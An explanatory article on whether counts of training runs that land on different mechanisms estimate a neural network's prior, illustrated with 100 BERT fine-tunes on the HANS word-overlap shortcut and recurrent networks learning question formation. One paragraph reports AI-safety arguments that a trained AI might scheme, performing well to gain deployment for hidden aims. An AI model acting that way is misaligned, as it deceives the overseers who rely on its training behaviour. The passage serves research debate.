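# Random-seed frequencies as estimates of a neural network's prior over mechanisms

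## What a count of training runs could say about a prior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts the weights at random values, then feeds the network examples in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. Chance enters this process in several places, so two training runs of the same network on the same data end with different weights. People usually ignore the difference because the two networks score about the same on a test.

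Sometimes, though, the two networks have learned to do the task in different ways. Suppose a researcher trains a hundred networks and finds that eighty learned one way and twenty learned another. The split may reflect a four-to-one lean toward the first way that this kind of network has before it sees any data, which statisticians call a prior. But drawing that conclusion requires assumptions beyond the count itself.

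### What a seed fixes

A computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A run is one complete training of a model under one seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the main sources of chance in a run: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, random alterations of the examples (data augmentation), and techniques such as dropout, which disables randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Some low-level calculations on graphics chips also vary very slightly each time, even with the same seed. In one test, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%, and the only remedy was to turn the behaviour off and lose about 15% in speed.

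How much the seed affects depends on the training recipe. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google. Every copy started from the same weights, pretrained on general text, and was then fine-tuned, or trained more briefly, on one task. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model from byte-identical weights in every run, so the seed could affect only data order and dropout. When they retrained four of the seeds with dropout off, 78% of the spread between runs on their main measure remained. Changing the order of the recordings was probably enough to produce most of the spread, though they had not ruled out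 the graphics-chip effect.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Ginjala and colleagues trained models on 460 hours of clean audiobook readings, using six seeds. On audiobook readings the models had not heard, their word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words a model gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a separate speech collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 of their text models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on in-distribution test data, but between 0% and 66% on sentence pairs that differ only in who did what to whom.

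D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Suppose a network learns to pick out stop signs from photographs in which every stop sign is red and eight-sided, and no other sign is either. A network that goes by colour and a network that goes by shape will give the same answers on all photographs of that kind, but they will disagree about a blue octagon. The training set gives no basis for deciding which is right, so an accident such as which photographs came first can determine which one you get.

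On familiar data, much of the spread between seeds is noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports pairs of seeds whose accuracy on the same test set differed by more than one percentage point, around an average of 94.42%. But once training ran long enough, seeds that did well on one part of the test set did hardly better than average on another part. Out of distribution, the spread comes from differences between the networks themselves. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which cut the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings ninefold, but the spread between seeds barely changed. The standard deviation of the ratio of the highest to the lowest accent-group error rate was 1.273 before and 1.219 after.

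The amount and variety of training data matter too, in a way that roughly fits the underspecification account. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean audio made the spread between seeds on the main measure about 1.4 times larger. Increasing it to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Ginjala and colleagues could not clearly separate the effects of variety and quantity.

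This also happens in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared language models that differed only by seed. Early in pretraining, their predictions diverged sharply even though every model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, kept falling.

### Mechanisms and functions

A mechanism is the internal procedure by which a trained network produces its outputs. It differs from the network's input-output function, which only specifies the output for each input. A child who has memorised the multiplication table and a child who adds four sixes will both answer 24 when asked for 4 × 6, and even a full list of their answers wouldn't show which method each child used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) borrows Marr's levels of analysis from cognitive science, which separate what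 problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. The function belongs to the first level and the mechanism to the second.

How a researcher counts networks depends on whether they compute different functions. The colour network and the shape network do, although they agree on the training photographs, so the researcher can tell them apart by testing them on a few blue octagons. Two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms give the same output on every input, so the researcher has to look inside them to tell them apart.

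### Seed share and behaviour rate

The seed share of a mechanism is the fraction of training runs under one fixed recipe that end with that mechanism. The behaviour rate is how often one trained model shows a behaviour across inputs or across repeated samples of its output. Both are percentages and are easy to confuse.

In the stop sign example, suppose two laboratories each train ten networks and show every network 100 blue octagons. In the first laboratory, each network calls 30 of the octagons stop signs. In the second, three networks call all 100 stop signs and the other seven call none of them stop signs. Both laboratories get 30% if they pool the answers across networks. But in the first laboratory the behaviour rate is 30% in every network, so the runs do not fall into separate groups. In the second, the behaviour rate is either 100% or 0%, and the seed share of the shape mechanism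 is 30%. Only the second laboratory's results are evidence of how training runs divide between colour and shape.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) contains a small real case of the second kind. Its experiments fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge "same" or "different", with five seeds per configuration, and only the batching of the data varied randomly between seeds. In two configurations, the scores fell into two groups with a visible gap on all three out-of-distribution tests. If each group corresponds to one mechanism, the seed share of the better solution was 3/5 for one model and 4/5 for the other.

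Other configurations in the same experiments showed a gap on only one or two of the tests, or none. Such results are common and awkward to interpret. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on an AI alignment forum, distinguishes runs that fall into a few discrete clusters from runs that scatter along a spectrum. If runs form a spectrum, the share of seeds assigned to each mechanism depends on where one draws the line between mechanisms.

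### From shares to a prior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, set out the formal picture for functions, and it carries over to mechanisms. Write P(m) for the prior mass of a mechanism m. This is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights already works by m, before it has seen any training data. Write S for the training data, and P(S|m) for the likelihood, meaning how probable the training answers are according to a network that works by m. The posterior is the prior reweighted by that fit:

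P(m|S) = P(S|m) × P(m) / P(S)

P(S) is the same for every mechanism and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so P(m|S) is proportional to P(S|m) × P(m).

The posterior is easiest to picture when all that matters is whether a network gets every training example right. If we draw random weights many times and keep only the networks that make no mistakes on the training data, the fraction of those networks that use each mechanism approximates that mechanism's posterior probability.

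Nobody trains useful networks like that, since almost every guess would fail. Real training uses an optimiser such as SGD, which changes the weights step by step. P_OPT(m|S) is the probability that the optimiser, starting from random weights and training on S, ends at m. If k of n runs end at m, the seed share k/n estimates this probability. Mingard and colleagues did the same for functions, typically by training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 small networks and counting how often each function turned up.

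P_OPT(m|S) and P(m|S) can differ. P_OPT(m|S) reflects the size of the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at a given solution. If solutions are lakes in a hilly landscape, the posterior P(m|S) is like a lake's surface area, and P_OPT(m|S) is like the area of land that drains into it. Large lakes often have large catchments, but a small lake at the bottom of a long valley can collect more rain than a large one on a plateau.

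To read prior odds off a seed share, four things have to hold:

1. The mechanisms fit the training data equally well.
2. Training lands on each mechanism as often as sampling from the posterior would.
3. The researcher has assigned each run to the right mechanism.
4. The runs are independent draws from the distribution that the question is about.

The effect of unequal fit is simple to calculate, and bigger than one might expect. Dividing the posterior of one mechanism by that of another cancels P(S) and leaves

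P(m₁|S) / P(m₂|S) = [P(S|m₁) / P(S|m₂)] × [P(m₁) / P(m₂)]

The posterior odds are the ratio of the likelihoods times the prior odds. Suppose that 0.002 of all random networks go by colour and 0.0005 go by shape, and that no other mechanism fits the photographs. If the two fit equally well, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior is 80% colour and 20% shape, the same four-to-one ratio as the priors. If a few of the stop signs in the training photographs have faded, the shape mechanism might fit slightly better, say by one nat of total log-likelihood. A nat is the unit of log-likelihood under the natural logarithm, and a one-nat advantage means that the data are about 2.7 times as probable. The shape mechanism's weight then rises from 0.0005 to about 0.00136, and the posterior becomes about 60% colour and 40% shape, even though the prior is unchanged.

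| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mass | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Posterior, equal fit | 80% | 20% |
| Posterior, shape fits better by 1 nat | about 60% | about 40% |
| Posterior, shape fits better by 10 nats | about 0.02% | about 99.98% |

A researcher who saw the 60/40 split and assumed equal fit would put the prior odds at 1.5 to 1 when they are 4 to 1. The one-nat gap in fit that causes this error is a total over the whole training set. Ginjala and colleagues trained on 132,553 recordings, so one nat would be less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat per recording, which no ordinary loss curve would show. Even the ten-nat gap in the last row would be hard to spot. Two models with the same accuracy to one decimal place may therefore still differ enough in fit to distort the estimated prior odds. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only functions consistent with every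 training example, which all have the same likelihood.

Researchers still disagree about whether training resembles posterior sampling. Mingard and colleagues found that the two agree closely in small networks, while Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think they are probably not exactly equivalent in real ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves for a simplified model that the answer depends on the network's width and depth.

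The heuristic reason Mingard and colleagues give for the agreement is that basin volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, which swamps everything else that could affect where the optimiser ends up. In the rain picture, a lake a billion times larger than another almost certainly has a larger catchment too. But seed counts are most interesting when two mechanisms both turn up in a hundred runs, and there the odds are more like four to one, a difference that other influences on the optimiser could easily swamp.

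The order in which a network learns features could make the count of training runs differ from the prior. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of the final model to the details of the training process, and notes that a feature the network learns early can remove the need for another that would have done the same job. Colour might be quicker to learn than shape, for example, and colour networks would then dominate the count even if shape had the larger prior mass. The post argues that it makes sense to reason in terms of priors and updates when path dependence is low, but that you have to follow the order of learning when it is high.

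Two different mechanisms can get the same label if both pass the same behavioural test. Looking inside the network helps, but the explanation may still be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry it out), and uses small logical circuits to show that the existing criteria for a good explanation have identifiability problems, meaning they can fail to single one out. A mechanism's share of seeds also depends on which differences the researcher decides to count. No two networks have the same weights, so every run has its own mechanism if all differences count, while coarse enough categories put all the runs under one.

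When training runs are not independent draws, it is usually because they share more than the question allows. The 100 BERT models all start from one set of pretrained weights, so their seed shares estimate how often fine-tuning from those weights leads to each mechanism. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would have produced even more variation, and Ginjala and colleagues make the same point about their own identical starting weights. For some purposes, even a thousand models fine-tuned this way are a sample of one. Discarding failed runs also changes the distribution if runs heading for one mechanism fail more often than runs heading for the other.

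### Ratios only

Even when all four conditions hold, a seed share gives only the ratio of prior masses among mechanisms found in trained networks. In the example, the split would still be 80 to 20 if the prior masses were a million times smaller than 0.002 and 0.0005. Counting trained networks can't reveal that 99.75% of random networks don't recognise stop signs by either method, because gradient descent skips those failures. Guessing weights at random would reveal it. Finding a network that works would take 400 guesses on average, so the two prior masses must add up to 1/400, or 0.0025.

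Real absolute masses are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing, from the distribution of starting weights, a network that behaves nearly the same as Pythia 31M, a trained language model that is very small by current standards. They got about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Seed shares can show that one mechanism has four times the mass of another, but not whether the larger mass is one in a thousand or one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

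Much of the interest in priors comes from arguments about the goals of advanced AI systems. People making these arguments also want ratios, but hardly anyone has measured them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motivations that would all lead an AI to perform about equally well in training. One is wanting to be deployed, or something close to it. Another is scheming, where the AI performs well because deployment would let it pursue some further aim. According to the paper, which motivation emerges depends on "implicit priors". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly separates what training selects for from what the prior favours. Others have tried to get the prior by counting possible goals. They argue that scheming is likely because many more goals are compatible with it than with honest good behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no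 evidence for AI doom* rejects that inference, and a comment under *The behavioral selection model* calls such arguments invalid unless they rest on the actual prior of neural networks. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, does appeal to that prior, claiming that random weights favour simpler functions, but Carlsmith says he has not looked into the claim in any depth.

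## One hundred fine-tuned BERT models and the word-overlap shortcut

It is hard to say what share of the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned use the word-overlap shortcut, even though the runs differed very little and the researchers knew beforehand to look for it.

### A training set that favours a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. The premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". The premise "I live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" get the label neutral, since the speaker might rent a flat.

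The models were fine-tuned on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten sources of written and spoken English, such as fiction, travel guides and telephone calls, and hired people to write three hypotheses for each premise: one that is definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that is definitely false.

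McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic, answering "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, is therefore right on about 89% of these pairs. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the heuristic correctly labels "The actor paid the judge" as entailment. It also gives that label to "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not follow from the premise.

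Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second crude rule about negation.

To catch models that rely on the heuristic, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set with the name HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers lexical overlap and two narrower heuristics:

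- The subsequence heuristic treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as true. It wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic treats any complete grammatical unit of the premise as true. It wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

Each heuristic has ten sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of the templates (the valid pairs) and the wrong answer in the other five (the trap pairs). The correct answer for every trap pair is "non-entailment", which covers both contradiction and neutral. A model that strictly followed the heuristics would score 100% on the valid pairs and 0% on the trap pairs, while random guessing would score 50% on both. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. People recruited online averaged 76% and did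 about equally well on entailment and non-entailment pairs.

### What the hundred runs did

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on MNLI for three passes through the data, varying only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples between runs.

On in-distribution test pairs, all 100 networks scored about 84%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Every network got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

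HANS split them apart, though only in one place. On valid pairs, the average scores were 96% to 99%. On the subsequence traps, no run scored above 14%, and on the constituent traps none scored above 24%. But on the lexical overlap traps, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The five templates behind those scores differ a lot:

| Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
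|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
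| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

In the first row, where subject and object swap places, the 100 runs averaged 19%, and one reached 66%. The single BERT model that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had tested earlier scored 0%. That score alone was not enough to conclude that fine-tuned BERT never uses word order to work out who did what to whom.

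In the last row, by contrast, every run labeled nearly every passive pair an entailment. Each run failed on the passive traps and scored at least 99% on the passive sentences where the inference is valid.

### Choosing a cutoff

To get a seed share, we have to sort the 100 networks into those that use the shortcut and those that use grammar. This was easy for the second laboratory in the earlier example, because each network called either all or none of the blue octagons stop signs. Here, each network's score on the traps is a behaviour rate, and the rates spread continuously from 5% to 55%.

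So the seed share of "uses grammar" depends on the cutoff. The scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If they followed it exactly, about 75 of the 100 networks would score above 20%, 43 above 30%, 16 above 40%, and 3 above 50%.

The obvious threshold is 50%, the score from random guessing. Very few networks pass it, and the best one does so by only five points, which doesn't prove that it learned the grammar. It wasn't guessing at random, because that would also give about 50% on the valid pairs, and every run scored at least 93% there. But it could have used some other surface cue. For example, some networks may have been more likely to answer "non-entailment" when a sentence contained "and". The networks did best on the traps with "and" (45%), but they also did worst on the valid pairs with "and", averaging 83% against 98%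 or more on the other valid lexical overlap templates.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found the same trade-off more generally across the 100 networks. For each of the three heuristics, networks with higher accuracy on the traps tended to have lower accuracy on the valid pairs. Part of the spread between seeds therefore probably comes from differences in how readily the networks answer "entailment", which has little to do with grammar.

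Even with a perfect cutoff, the word-overlap heuristic couldn't be a network's whole mechanism. It applies only to pairs with complete word overlap, which make up 0.6% of the MNLI training set. The 100 networks may well work mostly the same way and differ in how they handle this one rare kind of sentence pair.

The other problem is that the shortcut and the correct grammar don't fit the training data equally well, and equal fit was the first condition for estimating prior odds from a seed share. A rule about negation can handle 133 of the exceptions, which leaves 128. If a network that used grammar gained one nat of log-likelihood on each of these, its total advantage would be 128 nats. In the stop sign example, ten nats were enough to outweigh a four-to-one prior. But a network could also memorise the 128 exceptions and use the shortcut everywhere else, and then the gap in fit might be close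 to zero. We can't tell from the HANS scores which happened.

### Sorting the networks by their weights

Juneja and colleagues found a way to group the same 100 networks without using HANS at all. They averaged the weights of two networks and checked whether the result still worked. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two networks, the mixtures lie on a straight line between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

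At α = 1 this is network A, at α = 0 it is network B, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. For each pair of networks, they tried α in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each mixture on 512 MNLI pairs. If the loss doesn't rise along the way, the two networks are linearly connected, and researchers say that they lie in the same basin. (This is a slightly different sense from "basin of attraction", since it concerns where runs end up and says nothing about where they started.)

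The barrier height measures how far the loss rises. Writing L for the loss, it is

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = the maximum over α of [ L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)) ]

The part in round brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one network to the other. If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier height is at least 0.3.

This measure misses some barriers. If the loss along the line goes 0.4, 0.2, 0.35, 0.2, 0.4, the barrier height is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends, even though there is a bump of 0.15 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line. They computed it for every pair of networks and used a standard clustering method to group networks with small gaps between them.

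The method split the networks into groups of 88 and 12. On the lexical overlap traps, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. Every network in the smaller group scored below about 16%.

The match between group and HANS score is good but far from complete. The standard deviation of the scores is 11 points within the larger group and 12 points across all 100 networks. Based on the group means and spreads, the split accounts for a bit under a third of the variance in the scores. A low score doesn't identify the smaller group either, because eight or nine members of the larger group would also fall below 16% if its scores follow a bell curve. Juneja and colleagues describe the connection as continuous, since networks near the boundary between the groups score somewhere in between. A measure of how close a network lies to each group's centre tracked its HANS score better than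 the groups alone might suggest, with an absolute correlation of 0.65 using 256 sentence pairs and a stronger one using 512.

The 12% figure does not depend on a HANS cutoff, but it is not the seed share of the word-overlap shortcut. The 12 to 88 split is between two kinds of shortcut, not between a shortcut and real grammar. Networks in the smaller group seem to treat a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. Networks in the larger group make some use of sentence structure, but often through the constituent heuristic, which is also a shortcut. The smaller group tended to do better on the constituent traps, probably because a network has to find the grammatical units in a sentence before it can be misled by them.

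The larger group also had higher average accuracy on MNLI, 84.4% compared with 83.9% for the smaller group, a difference of about 50 of the 9,815 test pairs. This is another reason to doubt that the two mechanisms fit the training data equally well.

More importantly, the split depends on how the networks are trained. The clear division into groups disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. It was also absent when they started from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. A prior over random weights that depended only on the architecture would be the same in all these cases. The 12% therefore applies to one set of pretrained weights under one fine-tuning procedure. The length of training might also matter. In parallel runs on detecting duplicate questions, some networks near the boundary moved into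 the larger group late in training, while those deep inside the smaller group became more firmly stuck there.

### Swapping layers between networks

None of this shows where in the network the difference lies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) looked for it by stitching, which means building a new network from the early layers of one network and the later layers of another. If the stitched network still does the task, the later layers of the second network can use what the early layers of the first produce.

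One experiment took the ten best and the ten worst of the 100 networks on the lexical overlap traps and stitched them in pairs, joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with no adjustment at the join. The stitched networks lost almost no accuracy on MNLI when the join was early. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first network, pairs from opposite ends of the ranking lost a lot of accuracy, while pairs from the same end still lost almost none. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so the first nine or so seem to be functionally similar in the good and bad scorers, and the last few seem to differ.

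This is better evidence of different internal procedures than a test score is, because the difference appeared in MNLI accuracy alone and HANS was used only to pick the networks. It doesn't show what the procedures are. It also gives little evidence about the cutoff, because Brown and colleagues left out the 80 networks in the middle, and choosing only the extremes of a continuous range can make it look like two types. They also note that their "generalizing" networks are successful only in the sense of reaching up to 50% on the traps.

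### Equally attractive minima, or a prior?

McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to the shape of the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. They suggest that this surface has many local minima, points where any small change to the weights increases the loss, and that these are all "equally attractive" to a network like BERT. The starting weights and the order of examples would then determine, more or less arbitrarily, which minimum a run reaches. As remedies, they propose models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

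This account is close to the prior reading in some ways. If all minima are equally attractive, a seed share still measures the fraction of minima that use each mechanism. If 88 of 100 such minima use sentence structure, about 88% of runs will use it too. On a prior reading, the same 88% could come from only two minima, one of which takes up far more of the weight space than the other. Counting runs can't distinguish these two cases. The accounts differ mainly in how they interpret the spread across runs. McCoy and colleagues take it as a sign that the network's leanings are too weak to determine which mechanism it learns, while on a prior reading the frequencies measure those leanings.

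The results fit neither account neatly. If the minima were equally attractive and varied enough to cover most ways of doing the task, some of the 100 runs should have done well on the passive traps. None did, which suggests a strong lean toward the shortcut, though much of that lean could come from the training data. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% more data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely moved (84.4% against 84.1%). So BERT can represent the right distinctions, and a modest change to the data made it use them.

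The second condition for estimating prior odds from a seed share was that training samples the low-loss region evenly, and there is a hint that it does not. The loss rises along the straight line between a good and a bad scorer, but Juneja and colleagues connected the two by a bent path along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Networks along that path did worse on the traps. The researchers concluded that gradient descent finds the better networks even though the region around them contains many worse ones. If that is right, random draws from the region would favour the shortcut more than the seed counts do. The evidence is thin, because the researchers constructed the path and the networks on it are not a random sample of the region.

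When Juneja and colleagues refer to a prior over basins, they mean the bias that a pretrained model brings to fine-tuning, which is the only kind of prior these counts could estimate. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes about 74% of the variation in one of its experiments to the pretraining seed, which was the same for all one hundred BERT models.

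### Newer models and newer recipes

BERT dates from 2018, so these results may matter less for later models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) repeated part of the measurement with three seeds each for BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the lexical overlap traps, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so longer pretraining removes most of the problem on those traps. It still scored only about 30% on the subsequence traps and 41% on the constituent traps.

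Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT result is more surprising. They started from the same kind of pretrained BERT and reached a similar accuracy on MNLI (84.6%), but their three runs averaged 9.5% on the lexical overlap traps, compared with 28% for the 100 runs of 2019. Three runs is a small sample, but if the 2019 distribution applied, the average of three would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, which puts 9.5% more than two and a half standard deviations below 28%. The fine-tuning recipe is a more likely cause than chance. Ravuru and Srivastava trained for five passes through the data instead of three and updated the weights after every 1,024 examples, instead of BERT's default of 32. Nobody changed these settings one at a time, so it's unclear which of them matters. But it seems that changing the fine-tuning recipe can cut the average by about two thirds without visibly affecting the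 in-distribution score.

Larger language models have the same weakness when researchers fine-tune them on MNLI. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024 with roughly 70 times as many weights as BERT, on a small subset of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI and at least 99% on the valid HANS pairs. On the traps, averaged over all three heuristics, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, which is clearly better than the comparable average of about 15% for the 100 BERT models but still worse than random guessing. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far larger and generally used without fine-tuning on MNLI.

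Gao and colleagues give no spread between seeds for HANS, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models still vary as much as BERT did. Seeds still affect other scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in data order and the starting values of LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained in place of the full network. The scores varied by roughly twice the 3.4-point margin that comes from having only 1,000 test questions. But these are benchmark scores, and nobody sorted the runs by mechanism.

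Cost is probably the main obstacle to a modern version of the 100-run experiment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare for large models because each run is expensive, and its own experiments use three seeds. With three runs, the estimated share of seeds that learn a given mechanism can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

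## Small networks trained on data that fit two grammar rules equally

One problem with the BERT counts is that a few hundred MNLI pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so the shortcut and real grammar don't fit the training data equally well. Researchers can avoid this by generating their own data. If two rules give the right answer on every training example, the likelihoods cancel in the posterior odds, and any preference for one rule must come from something other than fit.

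### Two ways to form a question

To turn an English statement into a yes/no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "can" or "does" to the front. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" Two rules produce this result. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands. Only the hierarchical rule is correct English, but the difference doesn't show until the subject contains a clause of its own:

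- Statement: My walrus that will eat can giggle.
- Hierarchical rule: Can my walrus that will eat giggle?
- Linear rule: Will my walrus that eat can giggle?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear very few sentences of this kind and still settle on the hierarchical rule, so they must be born with a constraint that leads them to it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether neural networks with no such constraint could also learn the rule. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a small grammar, each ending with a marker that showed whether to copy the sentence or turn it into a question. The training data included sentences like the walrus one to copy, but none to turn into questions. The researchers then had the networks form 10,000 such questions and checked the first word of each. For the walrus sentence, "can" would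 point to the hierarchical rule and "will" to the linear one.

### One hundred runs of each recurrent network

McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They tried three designs for updating the summary (the SRN, the GRU and the LSTM), each with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier words while it writes its output. They trained 100 networks of each of the six types on each of two versions of the language, 1,200 in all.

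The paper plots one dot per network and gives no exact count for each rule, but the plot shows the extremes clearly. GRUs without attention and most LSTMs, with or without attention, chose the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time, although one LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary almost every time. If such networks turn up once in a hundred runs, a researcher who trained only ten would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. GRUs with attention were the only type with a strong preference for the main auxiliary, and their results varied a lot between runs. The SRNs showed little preference and often produced an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence.

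The results depended on which auxiliaries the language used. In one version they were "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change form. In the other they were "do", "does" and their negatives, which have to agree with the subject. Agreement gives a hint about sentence structure, and all six network types chose the main auxiliary more often when trained on the version with agreement.

Checking only the first word is a lenient test, though. McCoy and colleagues could analyse 65% of the full questions that the GRUs with attention wrote. Summing their categories gives 48% of all outputs with the main auxiliary in front, but only 3% in which the networks also removed it from its old place and left the other auxiliary alone. Many outputs looked like "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", which neither rule produces. The networks had learned something that picks the right first word,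 but it is doubtful that they had learned the hierarchical rule as a linguist would state it.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) followed this up with two kinds of attention. Content-based attention depends on which word is at each position, while location-based attention does not. The table shows how often the median network of 100 runs chose the main auxiliary.

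| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The median across runs doesn't give the share of seeds that learned each rule. A median of 1% means at least half the runs followed the linear rule almost entirely, but a median of 64% could come from a hundred similar networks or from two very different groups. The SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%.

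The low scores reflect a preference between the rules, not an inability to learn the hierarchical one. When McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs without attention on data that fit only one rule, the networks reached 100% first-word accuracy whichever rule it was. Small details of the architecture can shift this preference. A GRU keeps the numbers in its running summary between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has one set of numbers with no such limit. Adding the limit to the LSTM with location-based attention raised its median from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the matching GRU lowered the median from 78% to 54%.

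A second task counts against calling the GRU's 78% a prior for hierarchy. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical answer is "swims", which agrees with the zebra, while a network that uses the nearest noun will write "swim". The same type of GRU gave the hierarchical answer a median of 0% of the time, and every other sequential type that learned the task scored 5% or lower. Only a network built to follow the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favored the hierarchical answer on both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. When the researchers gave it the wrong trees, the medians fell to 5% and 7%.

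### Transformers, and when to count

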